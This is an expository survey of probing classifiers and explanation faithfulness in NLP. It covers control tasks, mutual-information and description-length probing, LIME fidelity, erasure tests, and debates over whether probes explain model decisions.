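Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it did not reliably make the hidden-layer probes more selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and barely reduced accuracy. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the usual probes were far larger than they needed to be. But on dependency edges, a probe with two hidden layers was still the most accurate after tuning for selectivity, scoring 92.8, compared with 91.0 for the bilinear probe and 90.5 for a probe with one hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang took the two-layer result as a sign that a bilinear probe misses some of ELMo's information about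 syntax.

Selectivity also complicates the comparison of layers. The linear probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first LSTM layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut for tagging. If so, the 0.6-point lead does not show that the first layer represents parts of speech better. The probe scored 96.3 on an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's static vectors, close to its score on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

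### What a control task controls for

A linear probe's accuracy on a control task varies with the representation it is trained on, so Hewitt and Liang's statement that only the probe itself can learn a control task is not quite right. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in their results gives control-task scores of 75.7 on the untrained LSTM, 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 on its second. The probe and the random labels are the same in each case, so the difference must come from the representations.

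*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after an odd result. It introduces a probe that queries the frozen model through a prompt instead of putting a classifier on its vectors. This probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had ranked it best. The paper suggests that random labels do not remove the representation's contribution. If the control score came from the probe alone, the probe should be able to learn the task from any representations.

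A control score therefore depends on both the probe's capacity to memorise and how clearly the vectors identify the word. Hewitt and Liang partly allowed for this when they proposed comparing the probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, instead of a thermometer. Selectivity is easiest to interpret when only the probe changes.

High selectivity does not rule out shortcuts in the data either, although Barez and colleagues take it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Random labels also remove shortcuts such as the one that let averaged word vectors succeed on the tense task. A probe that relied on this shortcut would have high selectivity because it would do well on the real task and badly on the control.

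### The argument from mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. Their argument has four steps.

1. Probing is an attempt to find out how much a representation R reveals about a property T, such as a word's part of speech. The natural measure of this is their mutual information:

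   I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the entropy of T, the average uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R.

2. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. If the probe assigns the probability q(t | r) to the correct tag t, its average loss is

   average of −log₂ q(t | r) = H(T | R) + KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The mutual information is therefore at least H(T) minus the probe's loss, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate, however complex that probe is.

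3. The model computes R from the sentence S, and by the data processing inequality a computation cannot add information. R therefore cannot reveal more about T than S does.

4. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one can work back from the vectors to the sentence. R therefore cannot reveal less about T than S does.

BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. The same holds for any property of the sentence, so we know before the experiment whether the property is encoded. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations.

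The argument is valid whether or not the network has been trained. A network with random weights also gives different sentences different vectors, so it preserves the information just as well. This fits the results of Zhang and Bowman, whose untrained LSTM did nearly as well as trained ones once the probe had enough data.

Step 4 is an idealisation because Pimentel and colleagues ignore the limited precision with which computers store numbers. A vector of 1,000 16-bit numbers has 16,000 bits, which is ample for a sentence but not for a book. In principle, this limit makes little difference for the short texts used in most probing studies.

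### Learning the task or reading the vectors?

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. They argue that learning the task means approximating the true probabilities of the tags given the vectors, which a probe can do well only if the vectors contain information about the tags.

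Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the design of control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores the label of every word in the training data and gives new words the most common label. Suppose 3 per cent of the test words are new and the most common label is right for 13 per cent of those. The table would then score 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or about 97.4 per cent, without any parameters to learn. Choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising labels in this way. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

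The two groups also disagreed about particular errors. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the hidden-layer probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although it is labelled singular in the data. They suspected that the probe detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined the two itself, and that the linear probe was less able to do this. Pimentel and colleagues replied that complex probes make fewer errors overall and so are less misleading. Complex probes do make fewer errors on average, but they may still compute some distinctions themselves instead of reading them from the model's representations.

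Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy by rearranging the same equations:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

On their reading, a low loss can come from either high mutual information or a low KL, which they identify with the probe learning the task. But KL cannot be negative, so the loss can never fall below H(T) − I(T; R), and a loss near zero always requires high mutual information. The formula is more useful for comparing representations, because a probe's lower loss on one than on another may come from a difference in either term.

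### How much BERT adds

Instead of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions, which keep the labels and impoverish the representation. For example, one replaces each of BERT's vectors with a static fastText vector for the same word. The gain is the difference in mutual information:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

where c(R) is the impoverished representation. They estimated it for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best one.

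BERT outperformed fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was −4.2 per cent of the total entropy. Under the theory, a gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors identify the word and so contain everything the static vector does. The estimates can be negative because real probes with limited data fall too far short of the ideal, so the form of the information still matters in practice.

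For dependency labels, the gain was positive in every language and largest in English, at 12 per cent. Pimentel and colleagues took this to mean that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline. But the 12 per cent is a share of the total uncertainty, 4.48 bits, and the static vectors already remove most of that. They leave 1.00 bit, which BERT reduces to 0.45, so it removes more than half of the remaining uncertainty.

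Zhu and Rudzicz found that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If one measures selectivity by loss instead of accuracy, its error as an estimate of mutual information is the difference between two KL-divergence terms plus a constant. The error of the gain has the same form, and with perfectly random controls the two errors differ only by terms that do not depend on the representation.

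The experiment that accompanies this derivation is less convincing. Zhu and Rudzicz trained more than 10,000 configurations of probes on multilingual BERT and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The two rankings correlated at 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. All these correlations are weak, and a researcher who chose a probe by one criterion could easily get one that scores poorly on the other. The derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, which is false for Hewitt and Liang's labels because a vector that identifies the word also determines its label.

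### Ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues suggested using probes to study how easy information is to extract, and acknowledged that many researchers who preferred simple probes already had this in mind. A model's later layers perform specific, limited operations on the vectors, so information that only an enormous decoder could extract is probably of little use to them. Information with a simple structure is at least available to them, but causal tests are needed to determine whether the model uses it.

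The difficulty is defining "easy". The number of layers in the probe is not a good measure, because a network with a single, large enough hidden layer can approximate practically any function.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure based on data compression. In their setup, a sender has a set of vectors and their labels, while a receiver has only the vectors. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If the two share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, transmitting that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident and correct probe makes the message short. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe at first, so a fair count has to include the bits needed to supply it.

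The online code includes this cost indirectly. The sender divides the data into S blocks and transmits the first block without any probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks, encode the third, and so on. The total length is

L = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | vectors of block i + 1), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

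Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i.

Suppose there are four classes and 800 labels, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block costs 2 bits per label, or 200 bits. With one representation the probe learns quickly, and the later blocks cost 1, 0.5 and 0.25 bits per label:

200 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 500 bits

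With another representation it learns more slowly, and they cost 1.8, 1.2 and 0.5 bits per label:

200 + 180 + 240 + 200 = 820 bits

Probes trained on all 800 labels might reach the same accuracy on both representations. The second code would still be longer, because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes unnecessary units during training. The two codes gave similar results. The table shows the online code lengths, in kilobits, for parts of speech and for Hewitt and Liang's control task.

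| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First LSTM | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

A code that used the same number of bits for each of the 45 tags would take about 5,100 kilobits. With the first LSTM layer, the real tags take 96 kilobits, or roughly a tenth of a bit per word.

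On the static layer, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. The random tag depends only on the word, which a static vector identifies, while the real tag may also depend on the context. But the code is longer for the random tags, because the probe has to learn them word by word. Under the variational code, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units shrank to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

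Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov repeated the standard experiment with different random seeds, the first LSTM layer was more accurate than the second in one run (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate in another (97.38% against 97.48%). The code length was always shorter for the first layer. On the static layer, accuracy correctly separated the real tags from the random ones in only two of ten probe designs, while code length did so in all ten.

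They then compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the static layer. For labelling phrase types, the random weights raised accuracy from 75.9 to 77.6 but shortened the online code only from 1,149 to 1,081 kilobits, compared with 570 for the trained model. For labelling parts of speech, the random weights shortened the code considerably more, from 462 to 294 kilobits, compared with 192 for the trained model. Researchers still need the random baseline with this measure, because mixing in neighbouring words can shorten a code without any learning.

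Code length measures ease only relative to a type of probe and a training method, which the sender and receiver have to agree on in advance. A task that is easy for a small multi-layer network may be hard for a linear classifier. Voita and Titov found that the choice of probe and training method affects code length less than it affects accuracy, at least among the probes they tried.

### Usable information and the trade-off with complexity

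Another approach puts this dependence into the definition. Pimentel and colleagues mention a theory of usable information by Yilun Xu and colleagues, from 2020, as a possible exception to the lack of attempts to formalise ease of extraction. One first fixes a family V of permitted probes, for example all linear ones. The usable information is then

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the lowest average loss that a probe in V can reach without seeing R, and H_V(T | R) is the lowest it can reach with R. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and the result of Pimentel and colleagues applies. If V contains only linear probes, a later layer can have more usable information than the input, which fits the rise in accuracy that Alain and Bengio explained by linear separability.

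The choice of V remains open. Later in 2020, Pimentel and different co-authors proposed "Pareto probing", which treats accuracy and complexity as a trade-off. The researcher trains many probes instead of choosing one, and keeps those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate.

Hewitt and Liang's scores show how accuracy changes with probe complexity. On parts of speech, a linear probe of rank 10 scores 97.0, and a probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 97.3. The extra complexity adds almost nothing, so the information is easy to extract. On dependency edges, accuracy rises from 89.0 with a bilinear probe to 92.3 with one hidden layer and 93.9 with two. Either only the more complex probes can extract some of this information, or those probes do part of the parsing themselves. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but they do show for which tasks the question arises.

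### What the data set contributes

The highest accuracy in Zhang and Bowman's experiment, 97.0 per cent, is only about 7 points above the baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so part-of-speech tagging largely tests whether a vector identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues doubt that the task is suitable for studying syntax in contextual representations.

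Relation classification in the edge-probing suite has a different weakness, the giveaway words that Tenney and colleagues found. In Voita and Titov's version of the experiment, a probe on the static vectors of the two related phrases scored 55.8 per cent. The score was 69.1 with ELMo using random weights and 77.0 with trained ELMo. More than half of the improvement over static vectors therefore came from a network that had learned nothing from context. A plausible explanation is that random weights mix nearby words into the vectors, which is enough for the probe to use the giveaway word.

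The size of the probe's training set also affects what the score measures. Hewitt and Liang made part-of-speech probes more selective by training them on fewer sentences, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. For dependency edges, the same restriction considerably reduced accuracy on the real task. No single amount of data suits every property, which is a reason to report the whole learning curve or summarise it with an online code.

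### Controls for current models

Assigning each word a random tag is a sensible control when a probe might succeed by memorising words. Many recent studies probe for properties of a longer computation, where other shortcuts are more likely, so they use different controls.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They copied single vectors from this reasoning into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled a vector "recovering" if the run then produced the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector alone. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 sets of questions in areas such as arithmetic, logic and common sense.

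Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by working out a vector's position and predicting the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two kinds of altered labels:

- In the origin control, every position in the reasoning gets one random label, which is the same for all questions. The probe can learn it only by recognising the position.
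- In the within-position control, the real labels at each position are shuffled among the questions. The success rate of each position stays the same, but the labels no longer depend on the question.

Their score is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering vector above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Llama, the real probe averaged 0.836, the origin control 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. Subtracting each control's score from the real probe's gives selectivities of 0.221 and 0.284. Position explains some, but not most, of the probe's success. On questions about causal judgement, the probe on Qwen failed, scoring 0.524, no better than the origin control.

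*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control for models that process artificial sequences. In one task, Parity, the model tracks whether a running count is odd or even, so every step has a correct label. For the control, each sequence receives all its labels from another sequence, which preserves how labels typically change over time but removes their connection to the input. Across ten shufflings, control accuracy on Parity stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while real probes scored at least 99.97 per cent. Because the control probes did no better than chance, selectivity here is the same as accuracy above the baseline.

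The paper also compares linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer. In a transformer layer where the linear probe scored 0.961, the probe with a hidden layer scored only slightly higher, at 0.969. In other models, where the linear probe scored 0.560 and 0.572, the probe with a hidden layer did slightly worse. The linear probe's low scores are therefore unlikely to result from it missing a non-linear code, although a different non-linear probe might still find one.

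In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test whether models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 represent how often a letter occurs in a word, for example the number of p's in "apple". They decided against control tasks because the probe's training and test data share no words, which they argue already prevents memorisation.

They are right about Hewitt and Liang's kind of control task. A probe can't predict the random label of a word absent from its training data better than chance, so its control accuracy would be at chance by design, and selectivity would add nothing to a comparison with chance. Conneau and colleagues had kept the target words in their tense task separate between the training and test sets for the same reason.

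But separating the words does not exclude every shortcut. Long words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could gain some accuracy from length alone. In one of the settings, the probe reads the vector at a word's last token, and different words can end in the same token, so the probe could learn that words with a certain ending often contain two i's. A baseline given only a word's length, or random labels for final tokens, would test for these shortcuts.

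### Transfer to other tasks and prompts

If a probe has found a direction that the model uses in general for a property, it should also work on texts unlike its training data. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on the 24 tasks for which it had not been trained. The probes scored above chance in 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks in both models. In Llama, their average score was 0.84 on their own tasks, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type (from one logical task to another, for example) and 0.65 on tasks of different types. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred worst, with averages of 0.55 to 0.60 on other types. The probes seem to rely partly on something the tasks share and partly on features of the task they were trained on.

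This does not test transfer to other prompts, because all 25 tasks used nearly the same instructions. Datta and colleagues did vary the wording of their questions, from "The number of p's in apple is" to "Counting the letter p in apple gives", but they used every wording for both training and testing. Their scores therefore do not show whether a probe trained on one wording would work on another. Testing this would require leaving some wordings out of the training data, as they did with words.

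## Fidelity, and why a probe does not claim it

Researchers measure a probe's accuracy against labels from outside the model, such as annotators' part-of-speech tags. They judge many other explanations against the model's own output. For example, a classifier f might label film reviews as positive or negative. One researcher trains a part-of-speech probe on f's layers, which should predict from the vector at "superb" that the word is an adjective. Another builds a substitute for f that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights to predict whether f will call the review positive.

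### Fidelity to the model's decisions

For a substitute model s and a set of N inputs,

fidelity = (number of inputs x with s(x) = f(x)) / N

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives this definition and notes that fidelity is more relevant than accuracy when the goal is to approximate a model rather than the truth. Suppose f labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. A substitute that copies all 100 labels has a fidelity of 1 and an accuracy of 0.9. A substitute that labels every review correctly is a better classifier, but its fidelity is 0.9 because it disagrees with f on the ten mistakes that someone debugging f would want to understand.

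The score also depends on the choice of inputs. A short list of word weights is unlikely to reproduce a large network on all reviews, but it may come close on reviews that resemble a particular one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, call this local fidelity. Their method, LIME, fits a new substitute around each input in four steps:

1. It generates variants of the review by deleting random sets of words.
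2. It runs f on every variant z and records f(z), the probability of "positive".
3. It gives each variant a weight π(z), which is larger the more the variant resembles the original review.
4. It chooses at most K words and fits a linear substitute g to the recorded probabilities.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², summed over all variants

The two-word review "Not good", for example, has four variants, counting the review itself. The table shows made-up probabilities of "positive" from f and from two linear substitutes. One substitute weights all four variants equally. The other gives the full review a weight of 1, each one-word variant 1/2 and the empty text 1/4.

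| Words kept | f | Substitute, equal weights | Substitute, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.156 |
| good | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.789 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.189 |
| none | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.822 |

If a probability above one half counts as "positive", both substitutes match f on all four variants, so both have a fidelity of 1. Both give "not" a large negative weight, −0.55 and −0.63. But one gives "good" a weight of +0.05 and the other gives it −0.03, so the word counts for the film in one substitute and against it in the other.

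The reason is that the effect of "good" on f's output depends on whether "not" is present. Adding "good" to "not" lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.10, while adding it to the empty text raises it from 0.60 to 0.90. A single weight cannot express both effects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear substitute if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggest showing users how well the substitute fits. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, lists stability and fidelity as major concerns with LIME.

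Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models whose predictions they could already explain. They trained logistic regression and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that each prediction depended on at most ten words. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of those words. This is good evidence that its explanations were faithful, but only for models simple enough that people could have understood them without LIME.

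LIME can reveal faults in a classifier. One classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94 per cent accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two topics, the classifier was only 57.3 per cent accurate, against 50 per cent for guessing. A part-of-speech probe would not have exposed this fault, because such a probe does not test which words influence the classifier's predictions.

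### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations could give a persuasive reason for a model's prediction without any information about how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such an explanation could do serious harm if a judge relied on it to assess a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

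An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that highlight content words and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a third criterion, called utility.

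Researchers have no standard test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing ones:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that a substitute whose decisions differ from f's is not a faithful account of f, which is what fidelity tests check.
- **The prediction assumption:** on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation is therefore suspect if it changes sharply between two nearly identical reviews that receive the same verdict.
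- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Tests that delete words from the input rely on this.

Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether these assumptions are valid. "Not good" is a counterexample to the linearity assumption, since the effect of each word depends on the other. The model assumption is doubtful because identical outputs do not show that s and f reason in the same way, and this is the inference that matters most for substitutes. Different outputs do show that s is not an exact account of f.

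### Erasure tests

An erasure test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and observes what happens to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that highlight parts of a text, use two such measures. Let p be the probability of the class that f predicts for the full review x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

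sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the highlighted words matter to the prediction, deleting them should lower its probability considerably, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. A low sufficiency score is also good, because keeping only those words should change the probability little if they are enough for the prediction.

In the example, f gives "Not good" a 0.90 probability of being negative. With words removed, the probability is 0.10 for "good", 0.70 for "not" and 0.40 for the empty text.

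| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| good | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| not good | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |

"Not" is clearly the better single-word highlight, but the two measures disagree on the best highlight overall. Highlighting both words gives perfect sufficiency. Highlighting "not" alone gives higher comprehensiveness, because f is more confident that the review is positive when only "good" remains than when no words remain.

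DeYoung and colleagues also scored methods that rank all words by importance, by deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words and averaging the results. The table shows these methods' scores for a film-review classifier built on BERT. "Agreement with people" measures how well a method ranks the words that annotators marked as evidence.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
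|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each word's vector. Attention weights agreed most closely with people, while LIME agreed with them barely more than random scores did but performed best on both erasure measures. So by these tests, the most plausible explanation was not the most faithful. Part of LIME's lead may arise because it sets its weights by deleting words, which is also how the erasure measures test an explanation.

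### What the probe and the substitute can be wrong about

Suppose a programmer swaps the positive and negative labels at f's output. The layers still compute the same vectors, so the accuracy of the part-of-speech probe does not change. But if a word-weight substitute had a fidelity of 0.95, its fidelity drops to 0.05.

If the annotators decide to tag "boring" as a verb form instead of an adjective, the probe's accuracy may change while the substitute's fidelity stays the same.

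| | Part-of-speech probe | Word-weight substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The vector at one word in one layer | The words of the review |
| Prediction | The word's part of speech | The classifier's verdict |
| Source of the correct answer | Annotators | The classifier |
| What a low score suggests | The layer does not make the property easy to read, or the probe is too weak or has too little data | The substitute is a poor stand-in for the classifier |
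| What a high score leaves open | Whether the classifier uses the property | Whether the classifier reaches its verdicts the same way |

A low probe score can therefore be a finding about f, for example that part of speech is easy to decode from its first layer but hard to decode from its last. A low fidelity score means that the substitute has failed as an explanation. If it disagrees with f on a third of the reviews, it should not be used to explain f's outputs.

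Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels to evaluate faithfulness, because the labels reflect what people think the model should do, and an explanation must also cover the model's mistakes. A probe's accuracy is measured entirely against such labels, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard even a high accuracy cannot measure faithfulness.

### A perfect probe for a property the model ignores

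The part-of-speech probe could be right about every word even if the layers above never used that information. Its accuracy would still correctly measure what the vectors contain.

Belinkov describes an experiment of this kind that he published with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy in 2021. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. In the film example, this would be like training f only on past-tense reviews and then finding that a probe can distinguish past from present tense using f's vectors.

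The probe's fidelity in such a case is undefined rather than low, because labels such as "adjective" and "past tense" cannot be compared with f's verdicts on a film. The result is misleading only if a researcher concludes from it that f judges films by their adjectives.

### A substitute that agrees for different reasons

Suppose f relies on the star rating that reviewers write at the end, while the substitute relies on words of praise. If every test review with four or five stars contains praise, and no other test review does, the two agree on every test review and fidelity is 1. They would disagree on a sarcastic one-star review that calls the film "a masterpiece", but this lowers fidelity only if the test set includes such a review.

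Adding more inputs does not completely solve the problem. Two programs could give the same verdict on every possible review, one by adding up weights and the other by looking up the answer in a table. They would have perfect fidelity to each other, but a description of how the first works would be false of the second. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general point that a substitute is a different model from the one it is meant to approximate.

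*LIMEtree* (2020), which uses decision trees as substitutes for the model, includes a version that adjusts the tree's predictions afterwards to guarantee perfect fidelity for some explanations. This is useful when an explanation must never contradict the model's output. But because the adjustment produces the match, the match is not evidence that the model takes the same steps as the tree.

Like a probe, the substitute can therefore have a perfect score and still lead to a false conclusion about the model's reasoning. But people usually offer a substitute, unlike a probe, to explain why f decided as it did, so wrong reasons are a defect in the explanation itself.

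### A probe for the model's own answer

The distinction is less clear if the researcher trains a probe g on layer l to predict f's own verdict instead of a part of speech. Its accuracy is then

(number of inputs x with g(f_l(x)) = f(x)) / N

This is the formula for fidelity, where the substitute for f is its first l layers followed by g. The probe has fidelity to f in the formal sense, and swapping f's output labels would now ruin the probe's score.

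Even so, the probe explains little about f's decisions. Its input is a vector that f has already computed, and f may have done most of the work in earlier layers, which the probe does not explain. If f ends with a linear step and the probe reads the vector just before it, the probe can use the same weights and match every verdict. High accuracy is more informative at a middle layer because it shows that the verdict is already decodable there. It still does not show which words led to the verdict, or whether later layers rely on the direction that the probe found.

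A probe trained on the reviews' true labels can disagree with f even when the probe makes no mistakes. If f is right on 90 of 100 reviews, a probe that always gives the true label agrees with f on only those 90. Alain and Bengio's probes on image networks were also trained to predict the correct class, which was not always the class the network chose.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) used a classifier, much like a probe, to predict a model's answer. They studied models in which one component selects words from a text and another predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers generally accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could also signal the answer through the words' positions, for example by selecting early words in positive reviews and late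 words in negative ones.

To test for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on only the pattern of selected positions, without the words. It predicted one model's decisions on IMDB film reviews 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The pattern therefore contained information about the decision, but as they point out, this does not prove that the predictor used it. Even when a classifier predicts the model's own answer, its accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the classifier relies on.

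A classifier on a network's representations can also be the model that makes the decisions. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) fits simple classifiers to a network's representations and uses their predictions in place of the network's. According to the paper, the resulting explanations are faithful to the simple classifiers and not to the original network. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier trained a deliberately bad classifier of this type, a logistic regression on features from an early layer of an image network, to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training images, every wolf stood in snow. After students saw LIME's explanations of the classifier, the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25 of 27.

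So a logistic regression on the same frozen vectors can be a probe, a substitute or the deployed model, depending on its labels and on what the researcher claims about it.

### Whether probing is an explanation

An explanation of behaviour should help us understand why f gives one verdict and not the other. The label swap reverses every verdict but leaves the accuracy of the part-of-speech probe unchanged, so that accuracy alone cannot explain any of the verdicts.

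The usual reply is that researchers use probing to answer a different question. Belinkov distinguishes questions about a model's structure, such as which parts are responsible for certain linguistic properties, from questions about its decisions, such as which words led to a particular output. He places probing among the methods for studying structure. This reply accepts the argument and limits what can be concluded from a probe. Even "responsible for" is stronger than probe accuracy supports, since a layer may merely pass on information from lower layers.

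The information in a representation can matter regardless of how the original model behaves. Suppose a company wants to reuse f's vectors in another program and needs to know whether they reveal the reviewer's gender. If a probe can recover gender from the vectors, the other program could too, even if f never used that information.

Surveys differ on whether probing counts as explanation partly because they define "explanation" differently. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, write that post hoc explanations mainly clarify a model's output rather than its inner workings, which seems to exclude probing. But they also count statements about what knowledge BERT-based models possess as simple global explanations. Calderon and Reichart define an explanation as an insight into some mechanism of the system, not necessarily the whole system,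 communicated in terms its audience can understand. Under that definition, a clearly presented probing result can explain something about f without explaining its outputs.

### Looking for structure that training did not ask for

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) argue that post hoc methods assume a model has meaningful internal units, sensible responses to missing words and written reasoning that matches its computation. Standard training does not require any of these. In their view, the methods are meant to recover structures that "were never created", so better methods cannot solve the problem.

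They define faithfulness by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires an explanation to predict how the output will change after an intervention:

| observed change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

where ξ is a chosen tolerance. The second, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the altered input. In the "Not good" example, the substitute with equal weights predicts that deleting "not" will raise the probability of "positive" by 0.55. The actual rise is 0.80, so the explanation fails at any tolerance below 0.25. The empty review probably fails on validity, since f is unlikely to have seen one in training, and its output of 0.60 may not mean anything.

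This objection is strong against explanations that depend on deleting words but weaker against probes. Madsen and colleagues say that probes violate agreement because the presence of information does not imply that the model uses it. But a probe's accuracy does not predict the effect of an intervention, so it can fail the agreement condition only when someone treats it as evidence of use. The claim that the structure was never created is also too strong for linguistic properties. Training can produce such structure as a by-product, as Zhang and Bowman showed by comparing trained and untrained networks.

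Their remedy is Steerling-8B, a model with interpretability built into its design. Training with masked words gets the model used to missing words, and its concept layer lets researchers calculate exactly how much each concept contributes to an output. They developed the model, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it.

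Probes could also be useful under the proposed design. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model's account of how the variable affects the output could be numerically exact even though the label is incomplete. A probe can help determine whether the variable contains information about gender.

### The difficulty of measuring faithfulness

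Methods that are supposed to be faithful often contradict one another. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reports large disagreements among methods that score the importance of input words, and cites evidence that their faithfulness varies with the task and the model. It also discusses some theoretical work suggesting that faithful post hoc importance scores may be impossible. The paper expresses strong scepticism about probing too, which it treats as another post hoc explanation.

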